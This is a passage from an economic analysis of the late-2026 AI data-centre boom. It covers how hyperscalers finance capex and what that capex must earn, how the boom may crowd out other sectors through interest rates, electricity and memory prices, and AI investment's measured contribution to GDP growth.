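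Bonds cost more, because companies must pay interest whether or not a new data centre earns anything. The four hyperscalers and Oracle sold less than $50 billion of bonds a year until 2024, $108 billion in 2025 and $277 billion in 2026 up to 11 November, according to Fitch Ratings figures in *KI-Anleihen* (2026). Lenders have started to demand higher interest because of the volume. A Meta bond issued in November and maturing in 2056 yielded 2.2 percentage points more than US government debt, 0.9 points more than a similar Meta bond had in April. About 28 per cent of this year's hyperscaler debt runs for more than 20 years, so the companies will still owe it long after they have scrapped today's chips.

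A hyperscaler can also rent a data centre that someone else borrows to build. Fitzgerald notes that Meta owns only 20 per cent of projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Private credit funds, which lend directly instead of buying bonds on a public market, supply much of this money. They usually want more interest because repayment depends on one site and one tenant, and the loan is hard to sell. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives the example of Lake Mariner, a site for Anthropic's computing, whose $3.2 billion of debt pays 7.75 per cent interest even though Google guarantees part of the rent.

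CoreWeave has nearly reached the limit of what it can borrow on its own credit, but lenders will still fund computing that a creditworthy customer has promised to pay for. In the third quarter its operating income was $207 million and its net interest bill was $846 million, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026). In late November its unsecured bonds yielded about 18 per cent. Yet the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that banks were preparing a $4.5 billion loan for it at 7 to 7.5 per cent, because Meta's contracted payments and the chips secure the loan.

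A supplier with strong credit can make it easier to finance a customer with weaker credit by guaranteeing the debt. A company set up for the purpose is borrowing the money to buy $35 billion of Google's TPU systems, which it will lease to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Epoch AI reports that investors accepted 5.75 per cent interest on $24 billion of this backed debt and asked for 8.5 per cent on $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not back. Part of the difference is due to the backed lenders also being repaid first. Such a guarantee lowers the interest rate, but few suppliers have good enough credit to give one, and each guarantee leaves them less able to give another.

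Selling new shares is the last resort. The company never has to repay the money, but shareholders are paid after lenders if it fails, so they expect a higher return, often around 10 per cent a year. On 1 June Alphabet priced an $84.75 billion share offering, alongside a $10 billion sale to Berkshire Hathaway, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). By the end of October Meta had announced plans to raise up to $95 billion, with about $35 billion of common and preferred shares offered at once and up to $60 billion of non-voting shares that it may sell gradually (NDTV Profit, *Meta Seeks Up To $95 Billion In Equity To Fund AI Spending*). A company worth trillions can raise a lot this way while its share price holds, but it can raise the least when investors doubt the spending.

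### The third quarter of 2026

In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the four hyperscalers and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter. The projection assumed that both would keep growing at the rates seen since GPT-4's release, 70 per cent a year for capital spending and 23 per cent for cash flow. Changing the quarter in which the trends start moved the projected date by a quarter either way.

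Figures in Finance.ua's summary of a Financial Times report show that the results arrived on schedule. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex.

| | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | When Epoch AI's trend had free cash flow turning negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion | mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | early 2027 |
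| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | third quarter of 2028 |

Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative two to four quarters early, though Alphabet's figure includes a European fine and the cost of stocking TPUs for sale. Amazon usually collects a lot of cash at the end of the year, so its next quarter may look better. Over the past twelve months, the four companies still had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion, 70 per cent less than a year earlier.

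The four companies lost about $900 billion of market value after the results, more than half of it at Alphabet, whose shares fell 13 per cent in a day. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributes the fall both to investors rejecting AI spending and to slower growth in Alphabet's search revenue. That growth had slowed from 17 per cent to 12, partly because people read AI summaries instead of clicking on links. Microsoft's shares rose after its results, and it was the only one of the four with cash to spare.

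The companies have also promised to spend much more than they have borrowed. At the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not started. Moody's counted $2.8 trillion of commitments at the four hyperscalers and Oracle in mid-2026, including $1 trillion of data-centre leases, compared with $770 billion of adjusted debt, which excludes most of these commitments. The commitments make it hard to cut spending quickly, although they are spread over many years and the companies could probably cancel or resell some.

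### How large a gap outsiders can fill

If the cash flow of Moody's six companies kept growing by 23 per cent a year, it would reach about $880 billion in 2027. The table shows by how much capex would exceed that cash flow, starting from $800 billion in 2026.

| If capex grows each year by | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2028 | Gap in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $480 billion | $1.2 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
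| 37% | $220 billion | $420 billion | $730 billion |
| 23% | $110 billion | $130 billion | $160 billion |

American companies sold a record $1.88 trillion of investment-grade bonds (those of borrowers with good credit) in 2026 up to 4 November, according to LSEG data in a second article titled *KI-Anleihen* (2026). The six companies could therefore borrow enough to fill the 2027 gap in any of these cases. By 2029 the 70 per cent trend would require more borrowing than that entire market, and only faster growth in cash flow could sustain it. Amazon expects revenue at AWS, its cloud division, to grow by over 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. If the six companies' cash flow grew by 40 per cent a year, it would catch up by 2029 with capex growing at 37 per cent a year.

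### What a dollar of capex must earn

An asset that lasts *n* years and has to return *r* a year on its cost must earn, after running costs,

*yearly income per dollar = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)*

About 65 per cent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35 per cent went on data centres, which have lives of seven to 40 years. If the buildings last 20 years and the required return is 10 per cent, then for each dollar spent, the servers and networking equipment must earn 15 cents a year and the data centres 4 cents.

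Running costs add perhaps 5 cents a year for each dollar of capex. A gigawatt of data centre uses about $0.7 billion of electricity a year. S&P Global (2026) puts the cost of building it at $25–30 billion, while Nvidia's chief executive, cited by The Information, puts it at up to $50 billion. Electricity therefore costs one to three cents per dollar of capex, which leaves a few cents for staff and repairs. In total, each dollar of capex must bring in 24 cents of revenue a year.

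If the servers last only three years, that rises to 35 cents. Both sums assume that a chip earns the same rent every year. But better chips lower the price of computing by about 31 per cent a year, and an old chip's rent may follow. With rent falling at a rate *d*, the first year's income has to be

*(r + d) / (1 − ((1 − d) / (1 + r))^n)*

per dollar of servers. The table adds buildings and running costs, and scales the result to the $730 billion that the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026.

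| | Servers last six years | Servers last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent stays level | 24 cents, or $175 billion a year | 35 cents, or $257 billion a year |
| Rent falls 31% a year | 37 cents, or $274 billion in the first year | 44 cents, or $325 billion in the first year |

A chip's lifetime matters most when rents hold up, because when rents fall quickly it earns little after its third year. Level rents are the better assumption in the shortage of late 2026, but the bottom row would apply in a glut. The required return matters less. With six-year servers, a dollar of capex must bring in 21 cents at a 6 per cent return and 28 cents at 15 per cent. Higher interest rates alone would therefore stop few projects that have willing lenders and paying customers.

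The assumed lifetime also changes reported profits, because companies subtract capex from profit gradually over the asset's expected life, as depreciation. If servers make up the same share of the $730 billion as they do of Alphabet's spending, they cost about $475 billion. Depreciating them over six years reduces yearly profit by $79 billion, while doing so over three years reduces it by $158 billion. All the hyperscalers remain profitable, but shorter server lifetimes would noticeably reduce their profits. The lenders behind Anthropic's TPUs settled on a five-year lease, which suggests that they don't want to depend on a sixth year.

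### Whether revenue is large enough

Anthropic spent around 60 per cent of its third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure. If OpenAI spends the same share, the two companies spend about $90 billion of their combined $150 billion in annualised revenue on computing. That is about half of the $175 billion in the most favourable case above. The two companies don't have to cover the full $175 billion, because hyperscalers also sell computing to other customers and use some for search and advertising.

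Comparing capex with the growth in cloud revenue gives a broader test. Amazon and Alphabet spent at least $370 billion on capex in the year to September, by Fitzgerald's quarterly figures. This spending must bring in $89 billion a year if servers last six years and rents hold (24 cents per dollar of capex), or $130 billion if servers last three years (35 cents). Over the same year their quarterly cloud revenue grew by about $28 billion, or $114 billion annualised, which is enough in the first case but not in the second. The test is lenient because cloud revenue also pays for programmers and salespeople, but some of the capex went into buildings that have not opened, which makes it stricter.

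Revenue must also repay earlier spending. The four hyperscalers will have spent about $1.4 trillion from 2024 to 2026. On the 24-cent assumption, repaying that requires $340 billion a year in payments for computing, or about $560 billion from final customers if computing stays at 60 per cent of what they pay. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach reports a similar estimate of $600 billion by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia, and puts actual AI revenue at $50–100 billion early in 2026. Another trillion dollars of capex in 2027 would raise the $560 billion to about $960 billion. For OpenAI and Anthropic alone to reach that, their revenue would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year for two years. Both have recently grown faster, but from a much smaller base.

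### When suppliers fund their own customers

Financing becomes circular when a supplier's money comes back to it as orders. Nvidia is investing $3 billion in Meta's share sale and AMD $1 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta* (2026). In February, Meta agreed to buy chips worth about $50 billion from Nvidia and $60 billion from AMD. Orders that large can't depend on investments this small. AMD also gave Meta warrants that can convert into roughly 10 per cent of AMD's shares. The warrants work like a discount paid for by AMD's shareholders.

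A supplier's investment in its own customer is more dangerous when the customer has little other money. Suppose a chipmaker invests $20 billion in a start-up that spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $20 billion of sales, though no one outside the two companies has paid for anything. If the start-up then finds paying customers, the investment has only covered its spending until revenue arrived. If it doesn't, the chipmaker loses its stake and the start-up's future orders at the same time, and the start-up's used chips compete with the chipmaker's new ones.

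Broadcom's guarantee carries some of this risk. Broadcom could owe as much as $29 billion, nearly twice its record quarterly revenue from AI chips. Unlike the start-up in the example, Anthropic has plenty of outside customers. But if it did stop paying, it would most likely be in a slump, when the racks would also sell for little. In the 1990s Lucent lent money to telephone companies that bought its equipment, and it lost both the loans and the orders when many of them went bankrupt.

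### Railways, fibre and what a crash would leave

British railway investment peaked at around 7 per cent of GDP in 1847, by the usual estimates. American telecoms companies invested a little over 1 per cent of GDP in 2000. The four hyperscalers' capex is now 2.3 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 to 1.7 per cent excluding their spending abroad. Epoch AI separately estimates that investment in American computing infrastructure was 1.4 per cent of GDP in early 2026, twice its share before the boom. AI investment is therefore already a larger share of GDP than telecoms investment was in 2000. If the hyperscalers' capex kept growing by 70 per cent a year, it would reach the railways' 7 per cent in a little over two years.

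British railway shares peaked in 1845 and lost more than half their value by 1850, yet construction kept growing until 1847. Investors had paid only a deposit for their shares and owed the rest in instalments as the companies built. Today's purchase commitments could prolong computing investment in the same way. Promoters abandoned about a third of the railway lines that Parliament had authorised. Many of the others still carry trains, but the original shareholders mostly did badly.

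The telecoms boom ended faster. Share prices collapsed from 2000, the carriers WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and the industry's investment roughly halved within three years. Most of the new optical fibre lay unused at first. Later owners bought it cheaply and used it to carry growing internet traffic.

An AI crash would leave less behind, because about two thirds of the money goes into equipment that lasts about six years. The buildings, grid connections and power plants would remain useful for decades. The chips would provide a few years of very cheap computing.

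Some earlier reasons for reassurance also no longer hold. Quartz quoted HSBC analysts, apparently in late 2025, who were not worried because capex was far lower relative to free cash flow than in the late 1990s. Most of that free cash flow has since gone. In July 2026 Fitch noted that American share prices were close to their dotcom-era level relative to a long-run average of profits (The Next Web's *An AI correction is now a top global credit risk, Fitch says*).

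### Forecasts for 2027

Nearly all forecasters expect capex to grow again in 2027, and many of them earn money from the boom. Morgan Stanley's estimate appears in *2 Konzerne zahlen über 40 Prozent* (2026), TrendForce's in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, and Gartner's in Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*.

| Forecaster | Whose spending | 2026 | 2027 | Interest |
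|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | four hyperscalers, Oracle, CoreWeave | $800 billion | over $1 trillion | borrowers pay for its ratings |
| Analysts' consensus, cited by Fitch | four hyperscalers, Oracle | $772 billion | $1.13 trillion | many work for banks that sell the companies' shares and bonds |
| JPMorgan | all AI-related capex | over $700 billion | $1.4 trillion | earns fees on bond sales |
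| Morgan Stanley | large cloud companies and specialist operators, without leased sites | not given | $1.66 trillion | leads Meta's share sale with Goldman Sachs; arranges CoreWeave's loan |
| TrendForce | nine American and Chinese companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | sells research to electronics firms |
| Gartner | AI infrastructure worldwide | $1.56 trillion | $2.4 trillion | sells advice to technology buyers and sellers |

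The forecasts differ mostly because they count different things. The consensus also leaves out SpaceX, which plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, three times as much as in 2026. Forecasts keep rising. Earlier in 2026, the consensus for investment by the four hyperscalers and Oracle in 2027 was $870 billion, according to the bond investor PIMCO (2026). Higher prices explain some of the growth. Gartner says more expensive memory is pushing up its figure for servers, so part of the extra money will buy no extra computing.

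Forecasters disagree about what happens next. Fitch expects AI capex to peak in 2027 and says recent events have weakened AI developers' pricing power (Boursorama's *Obligations d'entreprises* (2026)). JPMorgan expects spending to level off in 2028. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that all six hyperscalers it covers will have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029, although Microsoft has so far done better than that. 张 reports that Oracle plans to cut capex in its 2029 fiscal year and to stop relying on outside funding.

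By contrast, HSBC's private bank, which sells investments to wealthy clients, expects hyperscalers' sales to grow faster than their capex in 2027 (Asianet Newsable's *Cloud Revenue Expected to Outpace Capex Growth in 2027 Says HSBC Report*). This could be true of their cloud sales but is very unlikely for their total sales, since the consensus forecast is for capex to grow by 46 per cent. Epoch AI argues more convincingly that lenders should lend more now. They provided nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and its revenue is now many times larger. Epoch AI made this argument in August, before the October sell-off, but the terms of CoreWeave's November loan suggest that it still holds for computing with a creditworthy customer.

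Funding therefore looks sufficient for 2027. In the middle case, memory and packaging allow purchases of computing to grow by 89 per cent a year. To buy that much, spending would have to grow by 30 per cent a year if price-performance keeps improving by 45 per cent a year, or by 64 per cent if it improves by only 15 per cent. The consensus forecast for spending growth lies between the two. If spending levels off in 2028, as JPMorgan expects, purchases of computing would grow only as fast as price-performance, by 15 to 45 per cent a year. Chip factories and power suppliers could by then support faster growth, so the limit would be funding from investors.

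## Whether the computing boom takes resources from other sectors

Companies that build data centres compete with everyone else for loans, electricity, memory chips and electricians. Economists call it crowding out when one sector bids these away and others invest or produce less as a result. They disagree about how much crowding out AI has caused. In August 2026, economists at Goldman Sachs found only a small effect, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). In October, the economist Paul Krugman argued in *AI Versus Everything Else* that AI spending was already crowding out investment in the rest of the economy.

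### What has to give way

National accountants divide a country's output by who buys it:

*GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports*

Imports come off at the end because the other items include foreign goods.

Suppose AI investment rises by one per cent of GDP, about $320 billion in the United States. If nearly everyone who wants a job has one and factories are busy, output can't rise much. Consumption, government spending, other investment or exports must then be lower, or imports higher, by nearly $320 billion in total.

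The computing boom may leave spending in other sectors lower than it would have been without actually shrinking it. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment is growing by 0.85 per cent of GDP a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Boom Is Triggering ‘Dutch Disease’ In The US Economy*. Housing investment grew by about 0.5 per cent of GDP a year at the height of its boom. If the economy grows by 2.5 per cent a year and AI investment accounts for 0.85 percentage points of that, other spending can still grow, but more slowly.

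The crowding-out argument fails when many people are out of work, because new demand then creates jobs for them and raises total output. Other companies may even invest more because their customers have more money. In October, though, American unemployment was fairly low and inflation was high, so Krugman thinks crowding out is a reasonable worry.

Foreign financing also reduces how much the computing boom takes from other sectors. An imported server adds the same amount to investment and to imports, so no American worker has to stop making something else. But a country that imports more than it exports has to borrow the difference or sell assets to foreigners. During the technology boom of the 1990s, large amounts of foreign capital entered the United States, and other investment rose as a share of GDP alongside technology investment. Krugman finds no such inflow in the current balance-of-payments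 data. Without one, Americans have to import less of something else, export more or save more to pay for the servers.

Finally, AI could raise productivity enough for the economy to produce the data centres without producing less of anything else. Few companies report such gains yet. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells 2026), written for the Richmond Fed, describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries in which 89 per cent saw no effect of AI on productivity.

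Other sectors can also shrink for unrelated reasons while AI grows. Prices help to identify the cause. For example, housebuilders hire fewer electricians both when data centres outbid them and when people stop buying houses, but electricians' wages rise only in the first case.

### Interest rates

When data-centre companies want to borrow more and savers don't save more, lenders can charge everyone a higher rate. On 5 October 2026 the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5.3 per cent, the highest in more than 20 years, according to Mint's *The countries most threatened by turbulent bond markets*. Yields on inflation-protected bonds had risen by about a percentage point in six months, while long-term expectations of inflation barely changed. Lenders therefore wanted a higher return after inflation, which is consistent with strong demand for capital. Krugman, in *Who Dropped the Bonds?*,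 thinks AI is the most likely main cause.

The federal government was borrowing alongside AI companies, and its deficit is about 6 per cent of GDP. The war in Iran raised the price of crude oil by about 40 per cent, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) raised its forecast of global inflation in 2026 from 3.8 to 4.7 per cent. Before the war, investors had expected the Federal Reserve to cut rates, but in September it raised its policy rate for the first time since 2023. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, cited geopolitical developments. Noah Smith pointed out in August, in Noahpinion's *Are we watching the U.S. go bankrupt?*, that most of the rise in long-term rates came between 2021 and 2023, before hyperscalers borrowed on this scale.

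Goldman's economists estimated that AI borrowing had raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points, which might have reduced non-AI investment by $10 billion. That is less than 2 per cent of the $600 billion they expected companies to invest in AI in 2026.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use a model to estimate an effect on interest rates ten times as large, about half a percentage point. They find that AI productivity must rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the capex expected through 2027. They then calculate the interest rate in an economy where people expect further jumps of that size. People who expect to be richer save less, which raises the rate, while uncertainty about the jumps makes them save more, which lowers it. The half point therefore reflects optimism about AI and does not measure the effect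 of hyperscalers' borrowing, though Mint treats it as if it did.

If other investment falls in proportion to the rise in borrowing costs, a rise of half a percentage point would reduce it by about $100 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent of GDP. The true figure is probably between $10 billion and $100 billion. Goldman's estimate predates September, when rates rose fast, so it may now be too low.

Whatever its cause, a higher interest rate hurts housebuilders far more than AI companies. By the formula in the finance section, raising the required return from 6 to 7 per cent increases the income that a server with a six-year life must earn each year by 3 per cent. The same rise increases the yearly payment on a house financed over 30 years by 11 per cent. AI companies can therefore keep borrowing at rates that stop other projects.

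Krugman reports that the standard 30-year mortgage rate rose from about 6 per cent before the war to almost 7.3 per cent in October, which adds $431 a month to the payment on a $500,000 loan. AI accounts for about $165 of that if it raised the rate by half a percentage point, or about $17 if it raised the rate by 0.05 percentage points.

The extra interest that companies with weak credit pay on their debt has also risen, according to PIMCO economist Tiffany Wilding in Business Today's *US AI boom raises crowding out fears*. In Europe, the four hyperscalers and Oracle now sell nearly 10 per cent of new euro bonds from non-financial companies, and some European firms reportedly avoid selling their own bonds on the same days.

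### Electricity bills

Data centres can raise household electricity bills in two ways. They increase demand at busy hours, so grid operators have to run costlier power plants, and they require new lines and plants whose cost utilities spread over all their customers. Average American bills rose by 7 per cent in the first months of 2025, at least partly because of data centres, according to the Hindustan Times article *How America’s AI boom is squeezing the rest of the economy*. Gas prices and the replacement of old lines also push up bills, so a national average is weak evidence of how much data centres contribute.

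Capacity auctions give a better measure. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois and serves Virginia's data centres, pays power plants to be available during the busiest hours of a future year. It accepts the cheapest offers until they cover expected peak demand plus a reserve, and pays every accepted plant the price of the last offer accepted. When supply is tight, a small increase in demand can therefore raise the price of all capacity. The price was about $29 per megawatt per day for the year from June 2024 and $270 for the following year. In the next two auctions it reached the permitted maximum, $329 and then $333.

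A household that uses 2 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $20 a month for capacity at $333 per megawatt-day, compared with less than $2 at $29. Utilities pass capacity costs on to customers at different times, and bills include many other charges.

PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the last three of these auctions without existing and planned data centres, and found that customers would have paid about $23 billion less, roughly half the total. This is stronger evidence than most in this debate because it compares actual prices with an explicit alternative. But the monitor kept power companies' offers unchanged, and the companies might have retired more plants if they had expected less demand. Some planned data centres may also never open, in which case households are paying for capacity that nobody needs.

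New demand doesn't always raise bills, because a data centre on a grid with spare capacity can share the fixed cost of lines and plants with existing customers. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that, in the years to 2024, American states with faster growth in electricity use tended to have smaller price increases. In PJM's region, new demand raised prices because supply had become tight. Data centres used more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023, according to Wells.

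High electricity prices can also drive out factories. Electricity is often a third or more of the cost of making aluminium, so a smelter may close at a price that would have little effect on a data centre.

### Memory in phones, PCs and cars

AI's demand for memory has left less of it for other products. Wells reports that consumer memory recently cost over 170 per cent more than a year earlier. Some electronics shops stopped printing prices and sold memory at "market price". Micron announced that it would leave the consumer memory business to supply larger customers.

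This is the clearest case of displacement. If people had simply lost interest in new phones and PCs, the price of memory would have fallen. The size of the effect depends on how much memory a product contains. Suppose a $400 phone contains $40 of memory and the price of memory rises by 170 per cent. The maker's costs rise by $68, or 17 per cent of the phone's price. The maker can charge more, put less memory in the phone or stop making its cheapest models. Large makers with long-term contracts face a smaller or later increase.

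A $40,000 car might contain $100 of memory, so the same increase in memory prices would add only 0.4 per cent to its price. Late deliveries are a bigger risk for carmakers, because one missing chip can stop an assembly line, as happened in 2021. Carmakers buy small quantities of older types of memory, which memory makers have little reason to keep producing when newer types earn more.

The national accounts may not show this loss. If Americans spend the same amount on phones and get less memory for it, consumption in dollars doesn't change. Inflation-adjusted consumption falls only if statisticians account for the higher price of memory, and they may miss part of the change in quality.

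### Builders, electricians and equipment

Building a data centre takes many of the same workers and materials as building a factory or hospital. Goldman's economists found that gross margins on data-centre construction are more than twice those on other projects, which lets contractors pay more for workers and equipment. Jay Zagorsky, a business professor at Boston University, said in The National's *AI boom adds to inflation pressure as data centre energy costs surge* (2026) that the boom had raised concrete and steel prices and construction workers' wages.

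Electricians take years to train, so one who moves to a data centre leaves another project short of workers. Factories probably lose more electricians than housebuilders do, since data centres mainly need people with experience of large industrial systems. Transformer shortages affect both factories and housebuilders. Utilities need transformers to connect new housing estates as well as data centres. They plan to invest $1.4 trillion over the next five years, according to Mint.

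No published estimate shows how many houses or factories the computing boom has prevented. Construction of most other buildings shrank while data centres boomed. But data-centre construction, excluding servers, ran at an annual rate of only about $41 billion in July 2025, less than 5 per cent of private non-residential construction (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Even if each dollar had displaced a dollar of other construction, the loss would have been small relative to the whole industry.

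Other causes explain much of the weakness in other construction. High mortgage rates reduce housebuilding, and remote work has left offices empty. Factory construction was already falling from a peak in 2024, when companies were building subsidised chip and battery plants. Tariffs also raised the prices of many building materials, while the government largely exempted AI equipment. Data centres are more likely to displace other construction in places such as northern Virginia, where many of them need the same trades at once, than across the country as a whole.

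The boom also draws scientists out of universities. Wells cites researchers in Denmark and France who found that, over a decade, young AI scientists at top universities increasingly moved to company laboratories, and that the leading scientists among them produced less novel research afterwards.

### What AI investment adds to GDP

Reports that AI is holding up the American economy rest on growth accounting. A category's contribution to growth is roughly

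*contribution = share of GDP × growth rate*

Investment in information-processing equipment and software was about 4 per cent of GDP in 2025. If it grows by 25 per cent a year, it contributes one percentage point to GDP growth.

Rubinton and Patro (2026) of the St. Louis Fed estimate in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025. They counted information-processing equipment, software, research and development, and data-centre construction. These categories include much that has nothing to do with AI, such as office laptops and accounting software. They also include imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output when companies buy it.

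Correcting for imports reduces the contribution a lot. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, Bank of Italy, 2026) subtracts technology imports from investment in equipment and software. This correction cut the contribution by more than two thirds in the first quarter of 2025, when imports of computers rose at an annual rate of 236 per cent. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, Federal Reserve Board, 2026) uses slightly different categories, including power plants and grids. Axios gives that paper's quarterly figures in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

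| Quarter | Contribution before subtracting imports (percentage points, annual rate) | After subtracting imports | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | over 1 | almost 0.3 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| 2025, second | more than 0.6 | 0.6 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| 2025, third | more than 0.2 | 0.2 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| 2025, fourth | 0.75 | 0.14 | Soto and colleagues |
| 2026, first | about 1.2 | 0.73 | Soto and colleagues |

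The corrected figures for 2025 average 0.3 points. The consultancy Capital Economics also got 0.3 points for 2025 and expects about the same in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. For that to happen, contributions later in 2026 would have to be smaller than in the first quarter.

Subtracting imports may remove too much. When Nvidia designs a chip in California and a factory in Taiwan makes it, the import price can include Nvidia's profit. Unless statisticians also record that profit as an American export, subtracting the import removes some American output. Carpinelli and colleagues therefore also added up the output of the computer and information industries. That measure, which includes plenty of ordinary IT work, puts technology's contribution at 0.5 points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second.

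Growth accounting counts what the boom contributes to growth but leaves out any activity that would have replaced it. Near full employment, some of the electricians, loans and electricity that data centres use would have gone to other projects. None of these figures therefore shows how fast the economy would have grown without the boom.

The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025, and that everything else grew at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent. Furman disagreed with the many people who read this as proof that the economy would have stagnated without AI. Jacobs, in *Nearly all US growth in 2025 tied to AI and data center-related*, quotes him as saying that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and that the resulting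 growth elsewhere could, "in very rough terms", have made up about half of AI's contribution. The 92 per cent figure also doesn't subtract imports.

Growth accounting can also miss benefits. Economists at the Minneapolis Fed estimate that AI has raised share prices enough to add 0.5 to 1 per cent of GDP to consumption each year, assuming that people spend three cents of each extra dollar of share wealth. The extra spending would create jobs if many people were out of work, but in an economy near full employment it adds to the competition for workers and credit.

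### Displacement or coincidence

Other investment has been weak while AI investment has boomed. Krugman finds that, as shares of GDP, technology investment has risen since the start of 2023 while all other business investment has fallen. The research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics found in late 2025 that private investment was rising only because of AI (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

These comparisons show when other investment fell but not why. Tariffs, the end of the subsidised factory boom and the Fed's response to higher oil prices would have reduced that investment even without AI. Krugman's comparison with the 1990s is stronger evidence, because it shows that a technology boom can happen without a fall in other investment. But the 1990s had no comparable tariffs, and the federal budget moved into surplus, which left more savings for companies to borrow.

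The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* groups companies by whether their managers spoke positively about AI in calls with investors, then uses company accounts to compare the groups' investment. In the first three quarters of 2025, investment grew about 25 percentage points faster in the positive group than in the rest. The comparison can't show whether the first group crowded out investment by the second, because the gap would be just as large if the second group had never wanted to invest more.

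Goldman's economists come closest to measuring displacement, but their $10 billion estimate covers only the displacement caused by borrowing costs. They give no comparable total for two other effects they identified, the loss of construction workers and cuts to other technology spending by companies that have to pay for AI. They think these cuts have little effect on GDP because the companies still spend the money elsewhere. The cuts do hurt software firms that lose customers.

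Central bankers have mostly avoided blaming AI for inflation. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said in June that tariffs and energy had caused the recent rise in inflation. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, write in *AI and the global economy* (2026) that AI affects both demand and supply, so central banks can't easily tell whether an economy is overheating. The BIS also notes in *Progress and peril* that Asian suppliers have gained orders from the boom. Some of what Americans give up therefore becomes income in South Korea or Taiwan.

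Academic economists are divided too. In CPA Practice Advisor's *Is AI Distorting the Economy?*, Caroline Freund of the University of California, San Diego, argues that companies overinvest because they expect the winner to take the whole market, and so crowd out housing and manufacturing. David Ely of San Diego State University thinks AI has changed the make-up of GDP without distorting the economy. They disagree partly about whether the investment will pay off, since moving electricians from building offices to building data centres is no loss to the country if the data centres turn out to be worth more.

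### What the squeeze does to computing itself

The same shortages that hurt other sectors also make it more expensive to expand computing further. Higher interest rates add little to the cost, but higher memory prices add more. If memory prices doubled and chipmakers passed on the increase, AI chips would cost about 17 per cent more, based on memory's share of chip prices in late 2025. A fixed budget would then buy about 15 per cent less computing.

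Slok argues that higher interest rates can't correct the imbalance, because they weaken housing and car sales while AI companies keep spending. He thinks only more power, chips and infrastructure can correct it. But building these takes years and at first needs more of the same workers and equipment.

Political resistance could slow the expansion more than higher costs do. Households pay higher bills whether or not they use AI, and they vote for the officials who approve data centres. After the Democrats' large gains in the November midterm elections, economists and investors told CBS News they expected data centres to become slower and more expensive to build. They expected most projects that were under way or already had permits to continue, since proposals range from moratoriums to milder rules.

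AI companies could afford to cover much of what data centres add to electricity bills. PJM's market monitor attributes $23 billion of costs to data centres over three years. That averages less than $8 billion a year, about 1 per cent of what the four hyperscalers plan to invest in 2026. Regulators would have to decide how to charge data centres for the costs they cause, including any from projects that never open. Compensating phone buyers or families with new mortgages would be harder, because nobody can say how much of their extra cost comes from AI.

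## Whether fast growth in computing speeds up the whole economy

Computing could keep growing through the 2030s without the rest of the economy speeding up. Its effect on overall economic growth depends on its share of total spending, which can shrink as computing gets better and cheaper.

### Growth weighted by size

The economy's growth is roughly the sum of its sectors' contributions. Each sector contributes its share of spending times its growth rate, as AI investment did in the growth accounting above. A sector with 5 per cent of spending that grows by 20 per cent a year adds one percentage point. If its share falls to 1 per cent, it adds only 0.2 points, even if it grows as fast as before.

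In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why such shares tend to fall. When a sector's productivity grows fast, its products get cheaper, and unless people buy a lot more of them, the sector's share of spending shrinks while the share of slower sectors grows. Economists call this the Baumol effect. For example, performing a string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago, but the players' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods.

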